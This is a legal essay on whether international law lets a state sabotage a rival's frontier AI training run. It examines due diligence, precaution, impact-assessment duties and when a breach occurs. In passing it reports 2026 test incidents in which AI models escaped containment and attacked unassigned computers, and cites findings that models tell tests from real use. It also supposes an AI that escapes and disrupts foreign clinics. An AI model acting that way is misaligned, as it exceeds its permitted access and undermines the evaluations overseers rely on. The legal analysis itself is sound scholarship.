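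Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it originated in their territory. They think this rule clearly covers AI. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024. Six young people from Portugal had brought a climate case against Portugal and 32 other countries, and the court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them. In its climate opinion, the ICJ declined to specify when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad.

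The covenant is also an awkward basis for a claim against either of the two leading AI powers. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the United States has long maintained that the covenant does not bind it outside its own territory. Customary law might supply the obligation instead, but its territorial reach is no clearer than the covenant's.

State A does owe the duty to its own population, and a global catastrophe would kill them too. The right-to-life argument is therefore strongest on behalf of people State B does not represent.

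### How the evidence compares with climate science

The ICJ could set a strict standard for climate change because scientists had largely settled the central questions. Governments on all sides agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science. The IPCC had found that human activities had "unequivocally" caused global warming, with temperatures in 2011–2020 about 1.1°C above late nineteenth-century levels.

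There is no such agreement about AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalent to an IPCC report is the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second edition, published in February 2026, found that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. It also found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause one, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

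In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members are to assess the research every year without prescribing policy. The panel could eventually give courts an account of the science that most governments accept. That may be slow, since the IPCC was founded in 1988, 37 years before the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on climate change.

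Surveys of researchers are weaker evidence. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues also say these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but the footnote for that figure cites a separate survey as well, so it is unclear which survey the figure comes from. The respondents were also guessing about systems that did not yet exist.

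State B needs only plausible indications of risk, though, which is a much lower standard than consensus. It has to offer some account of how the harm could happen, and some evidence that parts of that account are true. Showing that the risk is above zero cannot be enough, because hardly anything has a risk of exactly zero. In *EC-Hormones*, the Appellate Body likewise set aside the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove a substance completely safe. Druzin and colleagues sometimes overlook this and argue as if any risk above zero were enough.

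By October 2026, the evidence of danger from AI is probably strong enough to invoke the precautionary principle. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests show that AI agents can escape containment and attack computers that nobody told them to attack, which is good evidence of a risk of damaging intrusions across borders. The evidence of a risk of extinction is weaker, because the break-ins do not show that a system could resist a determined effort to shut it down or could kill large numbers of people. Together with the warnings of many leading researchers, though, that evidence makes the risk hard to dismiss as merely theoretical.

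State A's government knows about its company's project and has not regulated it. If it has also not asked how the system might fail, it is disregarding the risk in the ICJ's sense. It can fix this fairly easily by commissioning a serious independent study and acting on the findings. If it then concludes in good faith that the remaining danger is small, it has not disregarded the risk, even if State B's experts would have concluded otherwise.

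### Would precaution also rule out sabotage?

State A can also invoke the precautionary principle against State B, because a cyber operation against a data center has uncertain and possibly serious effects. It might cut off hospitals that use the same computers, or disable the monitoring that keeps a dangerous system contained. State A might move the program somewhere secret or retaliate, and a conflict between nuclear powers could also be irreversible. If State B may not ignore plausible indications of risk from AI, it should not ignore plausible indications of risk from its own plans either.

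The climate opinion gives this objection some support. The International Court of Justice said that a measure against climate change could itself risk significant cross-border harm, and it expects states to use technologies that pose further risks "with prudence and caution". The objection also resembles Sunstein's complaint that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulating, doing nothing and everything in between all carry risks.

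State B could reply that the dangers are not equal, because extinction is permanent while an outage can end after a week. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome. State B could also act cautiously by warning State A, sparing shared services and choosing reversible effects. This reply is fair for a limited operation if the threat is real and milder measures have failed. It does not work for covert attacks that degrade a training run, because State B could not predict how the resulting system would behave. It also fails if the sabotage carries a substantial risk of war, since acting and holding back might then both end in catastrophe.

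Even if State B wins this argument, it has shown only that sabotage might be prudent. The European Communities also had a precautionary reason for their ban in *EC-Hormones*, and the Appellate Body still held them to their trade obligations. Precaution likewise does not release State B from its duty to stay out of State A's affairs. It can make State A's duty of care more demanding, and so make a breach easier to establish, but State B still cannot treat a plausible suspicion of a breach as a breach.

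## Duties to assess, notify and consult before harm occurs

Precaution can raise the standard of care that State A owes, but State B still has to show a breach, ideally one whose date it can establish without waiting for a disaster. Breaches of procedural duties are the best candidates. These duties require a state to study how a project could affect other countries, warn them and discuss it with them.

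Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. But an assessment is due before the project starts, so the state is in breach if the project starts without one, even if nobody is ever hurt. This breach is also fairly easy to prove, because whether the government had an assessment on the day training began is harder to dispute than whether it took reasonable care.

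### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

In the early 2000s two companies planned pulp mills on Uruguay's side of the river that separates it from Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission of works that might affect the river, to notify the other country if significant damage was possible, and to negotiate if that country objected.

Uruguay did this in the wrong order. It gave the first mill its initial environmental authorization on 9 October 2003 and began sending Argentina the impact assessment on 27 October. It authorized the second mill, Orion, in February 2005, and Argentina received that file between August 2005 and January 2006. The commission had asked for information several times, but Uruguay gave it only a summary of the first mill's assessment, intended for the public. Uruguay also let the company lay Orion's foundations while the two governments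 were still negotiating. Uruguay called this preparatory work, but the judges considered it part of the construction.

In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice (2010) held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and by eleven votes to three that it had not breached its obligations to protect the river. The evidence of pollution was weak. According to the judgment, the Orion mill contributed about 15 of the roughly 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus that entered the river each year. One reading for chlorinated compounds was more than twice the permitted level, but nobody showed that it was more than an isolated episode.

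The International Court of Justice said that the duties to assess, notify and consult are linked to the duty to prevent harm, but that a state is responsible for a breach of each separately. State B can therefore complain about a missing assessment without proving any harm, but it cannot use the missing assessment to prove that State A's program is unlawfully dangerous.

Argentina gained little from winning on procedure. It asked the court to order Uruguay to dismantle the Orion mill, but the court refused because Uruguay would have been free to build it once negotiations had failed. The court also refused compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture. The only remedy was its declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty. The breach had ended when the negotiations failed on 3 February 2006, so Uruguay had no continuing breach to stop.

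### The road along the San Juan

State B has no river treaty with State A, so it must rely on a duty that applies without one. In *Pulp Mills* the court said that general international law may now require an impact assessment where industrial activity risks significant cross-border harm. The court applied that rule in its December 2015 judgment on two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

Costa Rica had begun building a road of about 160 kilometres, much of it close to the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua complained that sediment from the works was washing into the river. Costa Rica had not assessed the risk beforehand. It pleaded an emergency, since Nicaragua had sent personnel into nearby territory that both countries claimed. The court did not decide whether an emergency can ever excuse a state from the duty to assess, but it found no emergency here, partly because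 the road would take years to finish. The studies Costa Rica carried out after construction started did not cure the breach.

The outcome resembled that of *Pulp Mills*. Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess, but Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The court again treated its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy and did not order Costa Rica to restore the site. It said Costa Rica would have to assess any further works that risked significant cross-border harm.

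State A might also plead an emergency, arguing that a rival will overtake it if it pauses to write reports. That argument is weak for a project that takes years to build.

In the other dispute, Nicaragua had dredged the river without a full impact assessment. The court found no breach because a preliminary study had shown no risk of significant cross-border harm. A state may therefore forgo a full assessment if it does an initial screening that shows no such risk.

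### Applying the sequence to a training run

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) gives the fullest account of these duties. These Prevention Articles are not a treaty, and they are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility. Some record existing law, while others, such as the one setting a fixed waiting period, go further than any court has.

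| Step | What the rule requires | What it would mean for State A |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Find out whether the activity could cause significant harm abroad | Have experts examine the planned system before training starts |
| Assessment (Article 7) | Evaluate the possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states | Study how the system could escape or attack foreign networks, and how bad that would be |
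| Notification (Article 8) | Send the findings and the technical information behind them to the states at risk, then wait up to six months for a reply before authorizing the activity | Send State B the assessment and hold back permission for the run |
| Consultation (Article 9) | Seek acceptable preventive measures in good faith | Discuss containment, outside testing and ways to shut the system down |
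| Monitoring (Article 12) | Keep exchanging relevant information while the activity lasts | Repeat the tests as the system improves, and report any escape quickly |

The Prevention Articles assume that a government authorizes dangerous activities, but State A does not license AI training at all. That shouldn't exempt it from their requirements. The International Law Commission considers states obliged to identify risky activities, and in *Pulp Mills* the court said that an assessment must come before a project's "implementation". Without a licensing date, the assessment is due by the start of the training run at the latest.

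The Commission's screening test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so State A's sincere belief that the system is safe would not be enough. The Commission also expects states to reassess the risk when circumstances change, and gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. An AI system can change similarly if it acquires unpredicted abilities during training. Letting a finished system conduct AI research would also be a major change in the activity, so State A would arguably need a new assessment before the third of the five stages.

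The 2025 climate opinion published by the United Nations supports most of this sequence. The judges described impact assessment as part of a general duty on states to assess environmental risks. They accepted that a state may cover many ordinary sources of emissions with a general procedure, but said particularly significant projects need individual assessments. By analogy, State A could cover thousands of small models with one procedure but would have to assess a frontier training run individually. The court was more cautious about notification, saying that due diligence only "sometimes" requires it, when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to consult to decide how to address that risk.

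Consultation does not give State B a veto. The two states are supposed to balance their interests, and Article 10 of the Prevention Articles lists factors to consider, including the activity's benefits, the cost of prevention and the availability of alternatives. Another factor is the standard that the complaining state applies to its own similar activities. This could weaken State B's complaint if it has a frontier program and assesses none of its own training runs.

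### Does the duty reach beyond the environment?

State A can object that all these cases concern rivers and that the climate opinion concerns risks to the environment. Courts derive the duties to assess, notify and consult from the general duty to prevent harm, so the dispute over whether that general duty covers AI extends to these duties too.

The Prevention Articles protect people and property as well as the environment, and under Article 7 an environmental impact assessment is only one part of the assessment a state must make. But the articles are hard to apply to AI because they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. In the International Law Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, they cover the risk that the depot will explode but not the risk that the owner will use the weapons in a war.

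The duties cover the risk of losing control of an AI, as they cover the risk of a weapons depot exploding, but they don't cover the military advantage the AI might give State A. State A would reply that software has no explosive properties. The International Law Commission does say that the activity must have a "physical quality" from which the consequences flow, and a program that shuts down a hospital by sending it messages meets that test only if the test is read broadly.

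The duty to assess probably covers about the same harms as the no-harm rule, meaning deaths and physical destruction abroad but not economic disruption alone.

### Who would have to be told

Article 8 requires notice to every state "likely to be affected", whether or not it shares a border with State A. A pulp mill usually affects one neighbour, but an AI system that could copy itself across the internet might affect every country connected to it. State A can hardly negotiate separately with nearly two hundred governments. The Commission suggests that when many states are at risk, they exchange information through a competent international organisation. No organisation has that role for AI, but State A could still send every government the same notice and consult those that ask.

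Suppose State C's testing institute is the first to discover that the company's model can escape from its test environment. Dasgupta and Gupta (2025), in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*, argue that any state that knows of an impending disaster should have to warn those at risk. Their examples include a country whose instruments detect signs of an earthquake elsewhere. They call this duty an emerging norm, while the duty of the state where the danger originates is well established. If State C stayed silent, State B would therefore have little basis for a countermeasure against it, but could complain about State A.

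### Could a company's system card serve as the assessment?

Frontier developers commonly publish a system card when they release a model, describing the model's abilities, the safety tests the company ran and the risks it found. State A might say that this document already satisfies the duty to assess.

Uruguay made a similar argument, saying that the two mill companies had told the river commission about their plans before Uruguay authorized the mills. The International Court of Justice held that the duty to inform belonged to the state and that information from the companies could not replace it. The ruling interpreted the 1975 treaty, but the same reasoning applies to AI, so a government does not meet a duty to notify by letting a company post a file on its website.

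The system card can still be useful. The International Law Commission notes that operators normally carry out assessments under guidelines from the state. It presumes that the state will then designate an authority to evaluate the assessment and will accept responsibility for the conclusions. If State A's experts checked a draft system card, filled the gaps and sent the result to State B, it would not matter that the company wrote the draft.

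The timing of disclosure is harder to fix, because a system card published at release comes after training and often after months of internal use, when the company has already made the decisions that worry State B. A company that never releases its system may never publish one. California requires companies to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. This comes closer to timely notice, but the summaries go to California authorities, not to foreign governments.

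State B would find it hard to challenge a weak assessment if State A produced one on time. In *Pulp Mills* the court found that general international law does not specify what an impact assessment must contain, and left this largely to each state's domestic law. A European convention on cross-border assessments goes further, requiring, among other things, a description of gaps in knowledge and of reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead. It binds only its parties, though State B could propose it as a model. A two-page memo declaring the system safe would probably fail for lack of due diligence, but State B would then again have to argue about whether State A took reasonable care.

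### National security and secrecy

Article 14 of the Prevention Articles lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets. A frontier program could involve both, so State A would not have to hand over model weights, training methods or the location of its servers.

The exception covers only sharing information, so State A would still have to conduct the assessment. It would also have to cooperate in good faith and disclose as much as it could. According to the International Law Commission, this includes a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. State A could tell State B that it was training a system able to automate AI research, explain what might go wrong and describe its plans for a shutdown without revealing how the system worked.

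Notification is harder when the program is a secret military one, because even a general warning reveals that it exists. Under MAIM, State A also has a practical reason to stay quiet, since describing the danger makes sabotage more likely. State A could cite this risk as a security reason for withholding nearly everything, and the excuse becomes more convincing the more openly State B threatens sabotage. A government that wants its rivals to notify it would be wise to promise not to use the notices to select targets.

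### What State B could demand

State B should begin by formally requesting notification. Article 11 allows a state that has not been notified to do this if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it is at risk. State B must send a documented explanation, and the International Law Commission wants more than "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". State B may therefore have to reveal some of its intelligence. State A must then either provide the notification or explain in writing why it thinks none is due. If State B remains unsatisfied, State A must consult with it.

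A request therefore makes it harder for State A to claim that it saw no risk and had nobody to notify. If State A ignores a documented warning, State B can show a tribunal a dated record of that refusal.

If the duty to assess covers AI and State A refuses to assess the training run at all, State B may take countermeasures, but only to make State A assess and consult. For example, State B could suspend its obligation to share research data under a science agreement, then resume sharing once State A had produced the assessment and consulted. It could not continue the countermeasures until State A abandoned the program, because State A had no obligation to State B to abandon it. Under the Prevention Articles, even a state's neglect of its duty to minimise risk does not make the activity itself unlawful.

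### The argument for a temporary halt

State B's best argument for disabling the data center is that State A has to assess the training run before it proceeds, so every further day of training without an assessment continues the breach. State A can comply only by pausing the run until the assessment is done. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay could neither build the mills nor authorize them while the treaty procedure was running, since negotiations would otherwise be pointless. Under Article 8, a state similarly waits up to six months for a reply, and Article 11 provides for suspending an activity for a reasonable period during consultations, "where appropriate". If State B took the data center offline and promised to end the operation once State A had assessed and consulted, it would be imposing only a pause that State A was already obliged to make.

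This is a serious argument, but its legal basis is uncertain. Uruguay's duty to wait came from the 1975 treaty. The court said the treaty was in keeping with general international law, and Uruguay conceded that a state must not carry out a project while negotiations about it continue. But in the Costa Rican case, where the duty to assess came from general law, the court ordered no halt. Under Article 11, State A itself arranges the suspension, and only where appropriate. When a state first introduces an authorization requirement, the International Law Commission lets that state decide whether activities already under way should stop while their operators apply.

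State A could also argue that the breach is over, because if the duty was to assess before training began, it can no longer be met. State B can answer that the duty of care continues throughout the activity, and that Costa Rica still had to assess further works on its road. State B's position is therefore stronger just before a new stage, such as internal use, when a short outage would delay the start and protect its chance to be consulted. An outage in the middle of training would come after the decision State B wanted to influence.

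Proportionality is another obstacle. State B's injury at this point is the loss of information and of a chance to be heard. An idle data center could cost the company many millions, and other customers may depend on it. The gravity of the risk counts in State B's favour. So does the usual practice of saving copies of a model during training, because it means a careful interruption need not destroy the work. But switching off the machines does not produce an assessment. If suspending the science agreement would probably lead State A to write one, State B will struggle to justify the outage.

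The halt would be easiest to defend if State A had rejected a documented request outright, milder pressure had failed, and the company was about to start using a plausibly dangerous system. State B would also have to announce the operation and its purpose. No international court has approved a countermeasure of this kind.

State A could also end the halt easily by commissioning a competent assessment, sending State B the findings, listening to its objections in good faith and then resuming training despite them. In *Pulp Mills* the court accepted that a state may go ahead at its own risk once negotiations have failed. State B would have delayed the project by a few months and learned much more about what State A was building, but the supporters of MAIM want to stop the project from ever being finished.

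## When a failure to prevent becomes a breach

If State A fails to produce an assessment, the breach has a clear date, but State A can end it by producing one. If State A had breached the no-harm rule itself, State B could insist that State A supervise the company properly, and stop the training run if nothing less would do. But State B wants to act during training, and under Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, the breach of a duty to prevent an event "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event does.

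Read literally, this means State A can neglect its AI company for years without breaching the no-harm rule, as long as no serious harm occurs abroad. On a second reading, State A breaches the rule as soon as it fails to take reasonable care, and harm matters only for reparation. State B needs the second reading to justify countermeasures before a disaster starts, because on the first there is no breach until then.

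### Roberto Ago's two conditions

The rule goes back to Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who drafted much of the International Law Commission's early work on state responsibility. In May 1978 he presented a draft Article 23. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 1476th meeting* (1978), a state would breach a duty to prevent an event only if the event happened "following a lack of prevention on the part of the State".

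That rule required both a harmful event and a failure to take adequate steps to prevent it. A host state would not breach its duty if a mob stormed an embassy despite adequate police protection, or if the police stayed away but no mob came.

Ago relied mainly on how governments behaved. He said they did not go to court or protest through diplomats until something injurious had happened. Governments had taken the same view in their answers to a questionnaire before a 1930 conference at The Hague. Austria had added that, even for diplomats and visiting heads of state, a failure to protect was not a breach unless somebody committed an injurious act. This is decent evidence, but it mostly shows when governments chose to complain. A state whose ambassador is unhurt has little to claim and may never learn that the ambassador was poorly guarded.

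Ago also accepted that a state can breach some duties before any harm occurs. For example, a state breaches international law by tolerating terrorist organisations on its territory that target another state, even if they have not yet attacked anyone.

### The ambassador who escaped

Paul Reuter, a French member of the Commission, gave the example of an ambassador who escapes an attempt on his life by his own efforts after the host state has failed to protect him. He asked whether the absence of damage meant that the host state was not responsible. He also asked whether everyone had to wait for a disaster before holding a state responsible for neglecting precautions against pollution.

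Reuter suggested looking at how well the state could have known the risk. If nobody can calculate a risk in advance, the need for prevention becomes clear only when damage occurs. If a state can define the risk precisely beforehand, it must take proportionate measures, and failing to take them is itself a breach.

Another member, Frank Njenga, thought the host state's real duty was to provide protection, and that it breached this duty by providing none. But when he proposed new wording for the article, he too required both a lack of prevention and the event.

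According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1477th meeting* (1978), Ago replied the next day that Reuter had confused the event with the damage. The host state had to prevent the attack, not just the injury. Since the attack had taken place, the host state was responsible even though the ambassador was unharmed.

Ago thought a state could have both kinds of duty over pollution at once. It breaches a duty to ban a particular practice by failing to ban it, and a duty to prevent certain discharges when its neglect allows one to happen. He analysed *Corfu Channel* in the same way. A state breaches a duty to warn ships by staying silent, but it breaches a duty to prevent an accident only if one happens.

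The members also disagreed about how to classify the duty of prevention. An obligation of result requires a state to achieve an outcome, and an obligation of conduct requires it to make a proper effort. Ago classed prevention as an obligation of result because the state must ensure that the event does not happen. Sompong Sucharitkul called it a special kind of duty, neither purely one nor purely the other, because a breach required both poor conduct and the event. Nikolai Ushakov doubted that a separate category existed. He pointed out that nobody could list in advance every event from which a state must protect an embassy. Nobody can list in advance every event a state must prevent from an AI system either, if the system can act in ways its developers did not foresee.

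Given Ago's answers, State B still has to work out what the no-harm rule requires of State A. State A can breach the rule during training if it requires State A to supervise its companies, but not if it only requires State A to keep significant harm from happening abroad.

### What the Commission kept

A version of Article 23 stayed in the draft for two decades. By 1999 James Crawford, an Australian lawyer, had taken over Ago's role, and the Commission's drafting committee deleted the article along with those on conduct and result. According to the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (1999), members agreed with Crawford that Article 23 was confusing. They also accepted that many obligations do not fit neatly into either class and that the classification made no difference to the rest of the text. But the committee kept the rule on timing, which is now Article 14(3).

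The deletion had a limited effect. Ago's article set out what a breach requires, while Article 14(3) only fixes its date. But because that date is when the event occurs, a state is still not in breach before then.

The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary gives the rival reading some support, because it no longer treats prevention as a matter of result. It describes duties of prevention as usually "best efforts obligations", under which a state must take all reasonable or necessary measures but does not guarantee that the event won't happen. This fits awkwardly with Article 14(3). If the duty is to make an effort, one would expect a breach when the effort is missing, and the Commission does not explain why there is no breach until the event happens.

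In the commentary, the International Law Commission also considers that the duty in *Trail Smelter* was breached for as long as the smelter's fumes continued, and that failing to suppress such an event can make the breach progressively worse. A duty to keep information from being published is different, because after publication there may be nothing left to prevent. An escaped AI system that is still attacking hospitals resembles the fumes, while leaked model weights resemble the published information. Even if State A was at fault for the leak, State B might therefore have no continuing breach to stop and could demand only reparation.

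### Genocide at Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007 the ICJ decided Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, usually called *Bosnian Genocide*. It found that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent it.

The ICJ called this an obligation of conduct, meaning that Serbia had to use all the means reasonably available to it but did not have to succeed. The duty arises as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Yet the court held that a state that could have acted and did nothing breaches the duty only if genocide actually takes place. It cited Article 14(3) and dated the breach from when the genocide begins.

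The duty and its breach can therefore start months apart. If a government learns of a serious risk in March, its duty to act begins then. If it does nothing and the killing begins in July, its breach dates from July.

Besson's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023) applies the same approach to preventive duties more generally. A state breaches such a duty only if the event occurs and the state's conduct is causally linked to the event. Serbia's failure did not have to be the only cause of the genocide to count as a breach. But the ICJ refused to award compensation because it could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Besson finds this inconsistent, since the court accepted a partial cause when deciding whether there was a breach but not when deciding on compensation.

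This judgment is State A's best authority, but State B has two answers. First, the ICJ warned that it was not stating the law for every duty of prevention, although it did call Article 14(3) a general rule. Second, while Besson regards duties of due diligence as continuing duties, she treats only some of them as requiring the event to occur before there is a breach.

If *Bosnian Genocide* does govern the no-harm rule, then, strangely, the better an act of sabotage works, the weaker its legal excuse. Suppose State A is hopelessly careless, and State B disables the data center just in time to avert a catastrophe. Because the catastrophe never happens, State A never breaches its duty to prevent it, and State B has no breach to justify what it did.

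### Why carelessness might be enough

Two governments could neglect identical AI laboratories in identical ways, yet only one laboratory's system might escape and kill people abroad. If the breach depends on the event, only that laboratory's government has done anything wrong. The outcome may be a fair reason for only that government to pay compensation, but it is a poor guide to which government took care.

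The rival reading can also fit the wording of Article 14. The article's third paragraph covers duties to prevent "a given event". If the no-harm rule is instead a standing duty to regulate dangerous activities, the second paragraph applies, and the breach lasts as long as the state's conduct falls short. One of the Commission's examples of a continuing breach is keeping a law in force that conflicts with a treaty. A state that lacks a law it is required to have seems to be in much the same position.

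The climate opinion gives this reading its strongest support. The International Court of Justice wrote that a state that does not exercise due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm "commits an internationally wrongful act". Responsibility requires a wrongful act that is attributable to the state, "whether the act causes harm or not". Causation matters later, when the injured state claims reparation. The court's examples of wrongful acts included failing to regulate emissions and failing to conduct an impact assessment. It added that the duty to stop a wrongful act applies whether or not harm has occurred.

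The first of these statements draws on *Bosnian Genocide*. Under both texts, a state is responsible if it did not take the measures within its power, but not merely because it did not achieve the desired result. In 2007 the court added that the state is responsible only if the event happens. In the matching paragraph of the climate opinion, the court did not include this condition and concluded that a careless state commits a wrongful act.

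### Why the climate opinion does not settle it

The General Assembly had asked about the legal consequences for states that "have caused significant harm" to the climate. The evidence before the ICJ established that greenhouse gas emissions had already caused such harm, so the court did not need to decide what would follow if states had been careless but no significant harm had resulted.

Some of their wording also supports State A. When discussing climate change caused by many states, the International Court of Justice described the wrongful act as "actions or omissions causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations. The remark that an act can be wrongful without causing harm gives State B only limited help. Ago agreed that damage is not an element of every wrongful act, but he thought that a state could breach some duties only if a particular event occurred.

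Governments had disagreed about when a breach of the climate duties occurs. Some relied on the rule about continuing acts in Article 14, and others on Article 15, which covers conduct that is wrongful only in aggregate, such as genocide or apartheid. The ICJ declined to choose, saying that the timing of a breach depends on the facts of each case and was beyond the scope of its opinion.

The opinion still leans toward the rival reading. It would be odd to write that a state commits a wrongful act by not exercising due diligence if this were true only when its carelessness led to harm. But the only judgment in which the ICJ has squarely applied Article 14(3) to a failure to prevent goes against that reading. In the dispute over the San Juan road, too, the judges dismissed the claim about harm to the river because Nicaragua had not proved any. The rival reading is probably the better account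 of how the law is developing, but State B takes a risk by relying on it, because a court could easily find that the law has not developed that far yet.

Article 14(3) also has a practical advantage. An event is much easier to observe than a lack of care, and this matters because State B may take countermeasures without asking a court first. During the 1978 debate, Juan José Calle y Calle, a Peruvian member, recalled the "claims industry" that had once forced weak Latin American countries to pay for damage they could hardly have avoided. If powerful states could act whenever they judged a foreign regulator careless, before anything had happened, they could abuse that power in a similar way.

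### A comparison with solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the closest technological comparison in the legal literature. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example with aircraft that constantly spray aerosols into the stratosphere. Nobody is doing this at scale. It could disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and if a long-running program stopped, temperatures would rise sharply. As with advanced AI, no dedicated treaty governs the technology, one state could go ahead alone, and the effects could reach people everywhere.

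Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the duty of prevention limits such projects before they hurt anyone. In her account, the duty has a backward-looking part, concerning past harm, and a forward-looking part, which a state can breach by creating a foreseeable risk of significant harm. She considers the forward-looking part more important, especially where harm would be irreversible, but concedes that no court has yet found a breach of it without material harm. She wrote shortly before the climate opinion, which did not find any particular state in breach either.

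Sulyok sets out three possible versions of the duty. Under the strictest, states must give up a technology unless they can be certain it will not cause cross-border harm. Under the middle version, they may develop it if they follow safeguards such as caution, openness and impact assessments. Under the weakest, they may go ahead if they take some steps to limit the side effects and repair the damage.

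Sulyok rejects the weakest version because it would defeat the purpose of a duty of prevention. She relies partly on *Bosnian Genocide*, where the ICJ said that a state cannot have satisfied a duty to prevent genocide if it took part in it. That reasoning applies well to a government that sprays the aerosols itself, but it has little bearing on one that fails to supervise a private company. The same judgment is also the clearest authority against finding a breach before the event occurs.

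For AI, the strictest version would make the training run itself a breach, since no developer can rule out harm with certainty. That is hard to reconcile with *Trail Smelter*, where the tribunal let the smelter keep running under controls. Sulyok cites the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain AI practices, as a precedent for banning technologies outright, but a ban made by legislation does not show that customary law contains a similar one. The middle version is more plausible for AI. It amounts to the rival reading, because the breach is the failure to put safeguards in place.

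State B's case is harder to make than the case against geoengineering. The aerosols would act on the atmosphere, which the environmental duty clearly covers. Their feared side effects would also come from a program working as designed, whereas loss of control over an AI system would be a malfunction that might never happen.

### The five stages with dates

In the running example, the two readings put the breach on very different dates. Suppose the company starts planning on 10 January and training on 1 March. On 1 April State B sends State A's government a documented warning. Internal use begins on 1 September, the clinics lose their booking system on 10 October, and the catastrophe comes on 1 December. The government knows about the project throughout and does nothing. The table assumes that the no-harm rule covers AI, and it excludes procedural breaches such as a missing assessment.

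| Stage | If the breach requires the event | If carelessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (from 10 January) | No breach | Probably no breach, since there is time to act before training starts |
| Training (from 1 March) | No breach | Breach from 1 March if the government should already have known of the risk, otherwise from some weeks after the warning of 1 April |
| Internal use (from 1 September) | No breach | The breach continues and becomes more serious |
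| Clinic incident (10 October) | Probably no breach, because the harm is too slight | The breach continues, and State B has better evidence of it |
| Catastrophe (1 December) | Breach from 1 December | The breach is at least seven months old, and State A now owes reparation for the harm |

If there is no breach until the disaster happens, State B has to wait nine months after training begins before it can take countermeasures. Even then, it must show that State A was careless and that the carelessness contributed to the disaster.

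If carelessness is enough for a breach, State B can act much earlier, but it cannot name the exact day the breach began. No government can write and enforce a law overnight, so the two states would argue about how long State A had to respond. The warning helps State B because it shows that State A knew of the risk by that date at the latest. As with a missing assessment, State A can end the breach by doing its duty, so State B still has no right to stop the project permanently.

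### Could the risk itself be the event?

State B might accept Article 14(3) and argue that the event has already happened. Ago's answer about the ambassador gives this argument some support, because he counted the attack as the event even though nobody was hurt. State B could say that an AI system's escape from its developer's control is like the attack, and that any deaths that might follow are like an injury the attack might have caused.

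Whether this works depends on what the primary rule requires states to prevent. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies against "any intrusion or damage", so an intrusion is enough for a breach even if it does no damage. The no-harm rule covers only significant harm, so an AI escape that harms nobody would not breach it. Governments could change this by agreeing to a treaty that requires each of them to prevent any loss of control. State B could then establish a breach as soon as an AI escaped, before anyone died.

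During training, the AI has not even escaped, so State B would have to argue that the event is the creation of the risk. Sulyok's account would support this, since it holds that a state can breach the duty by causing a foreseeable risk. Taken literally, though, it would put every state with a nuclear power station or a large dam near a border in breach, and the Commission assumes in its work on hazardous activities that states may run them with proper precautions. State B could limit the argument to unreasonable risks. But a risk is usually unreasonable because somebody has neglected a precaution, so State B would again be arguing that carelessness is enough for a breach.

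Reuter's test is a compromise, under which a state's carelessness is a breach if the state could define the risk in advance. After the break-ins of 2026, the danger of further intrusions probably meets this test, so a government that ignores it might be in breach before another intrusion happens. Nobody can define the risk of human extinction from AI with any precision. Under Reuter's test, a state's failure to guard against it would therefore become a breach only once the damage had revealed the risk, when it would be too late for anyone to respond.

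### What a minor incident proves

The clinic incident is the first event in the example that happens inside State B. It is legally separate from the catastrophe, though State B will be tempted to treat it as the start. If State A had a duty to prevent the incident and carelessly failed to, the breach concerns only an afternoon of lost bookings, and it ended when the company shut the copies down. The Medicare intrusion was roughly this size.

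The incident is more useful as evidence. Like the real break-ins of 2026, it shows that a system can get into other people's computers, but not that it could cause a catastrophe. It may also show that nobody in State A's government was watching. An expert who thought a catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably think it somewhat more likely after the incident.

The incident matters most because, after 10 October, State A knows that its own company's system can escape. In *Bosnian Genocide* the duty to act began when the state learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk, so State A now has to find out what went wrong and make the company fix it. If the government does nothing and a second escape shuts down an intensive care unit in State B, State B will have suffered significant harm and will have good evidence of State A's carelessness, which is enough for a breach on either reading.

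Several small incidents can also add up, as the fumes from the smelter at Trail ruined farms over years. If copies of the system kept breaking into State B's clinics, the total disruption could become significant harm even if each intrusion was minor. State B would not need Article 15, because its claim would rest on one growing injury rather than on a wrong that exists only in aggregate. It would still have to show that the harm was already significant, not just that the incidents were becoming more frequent.

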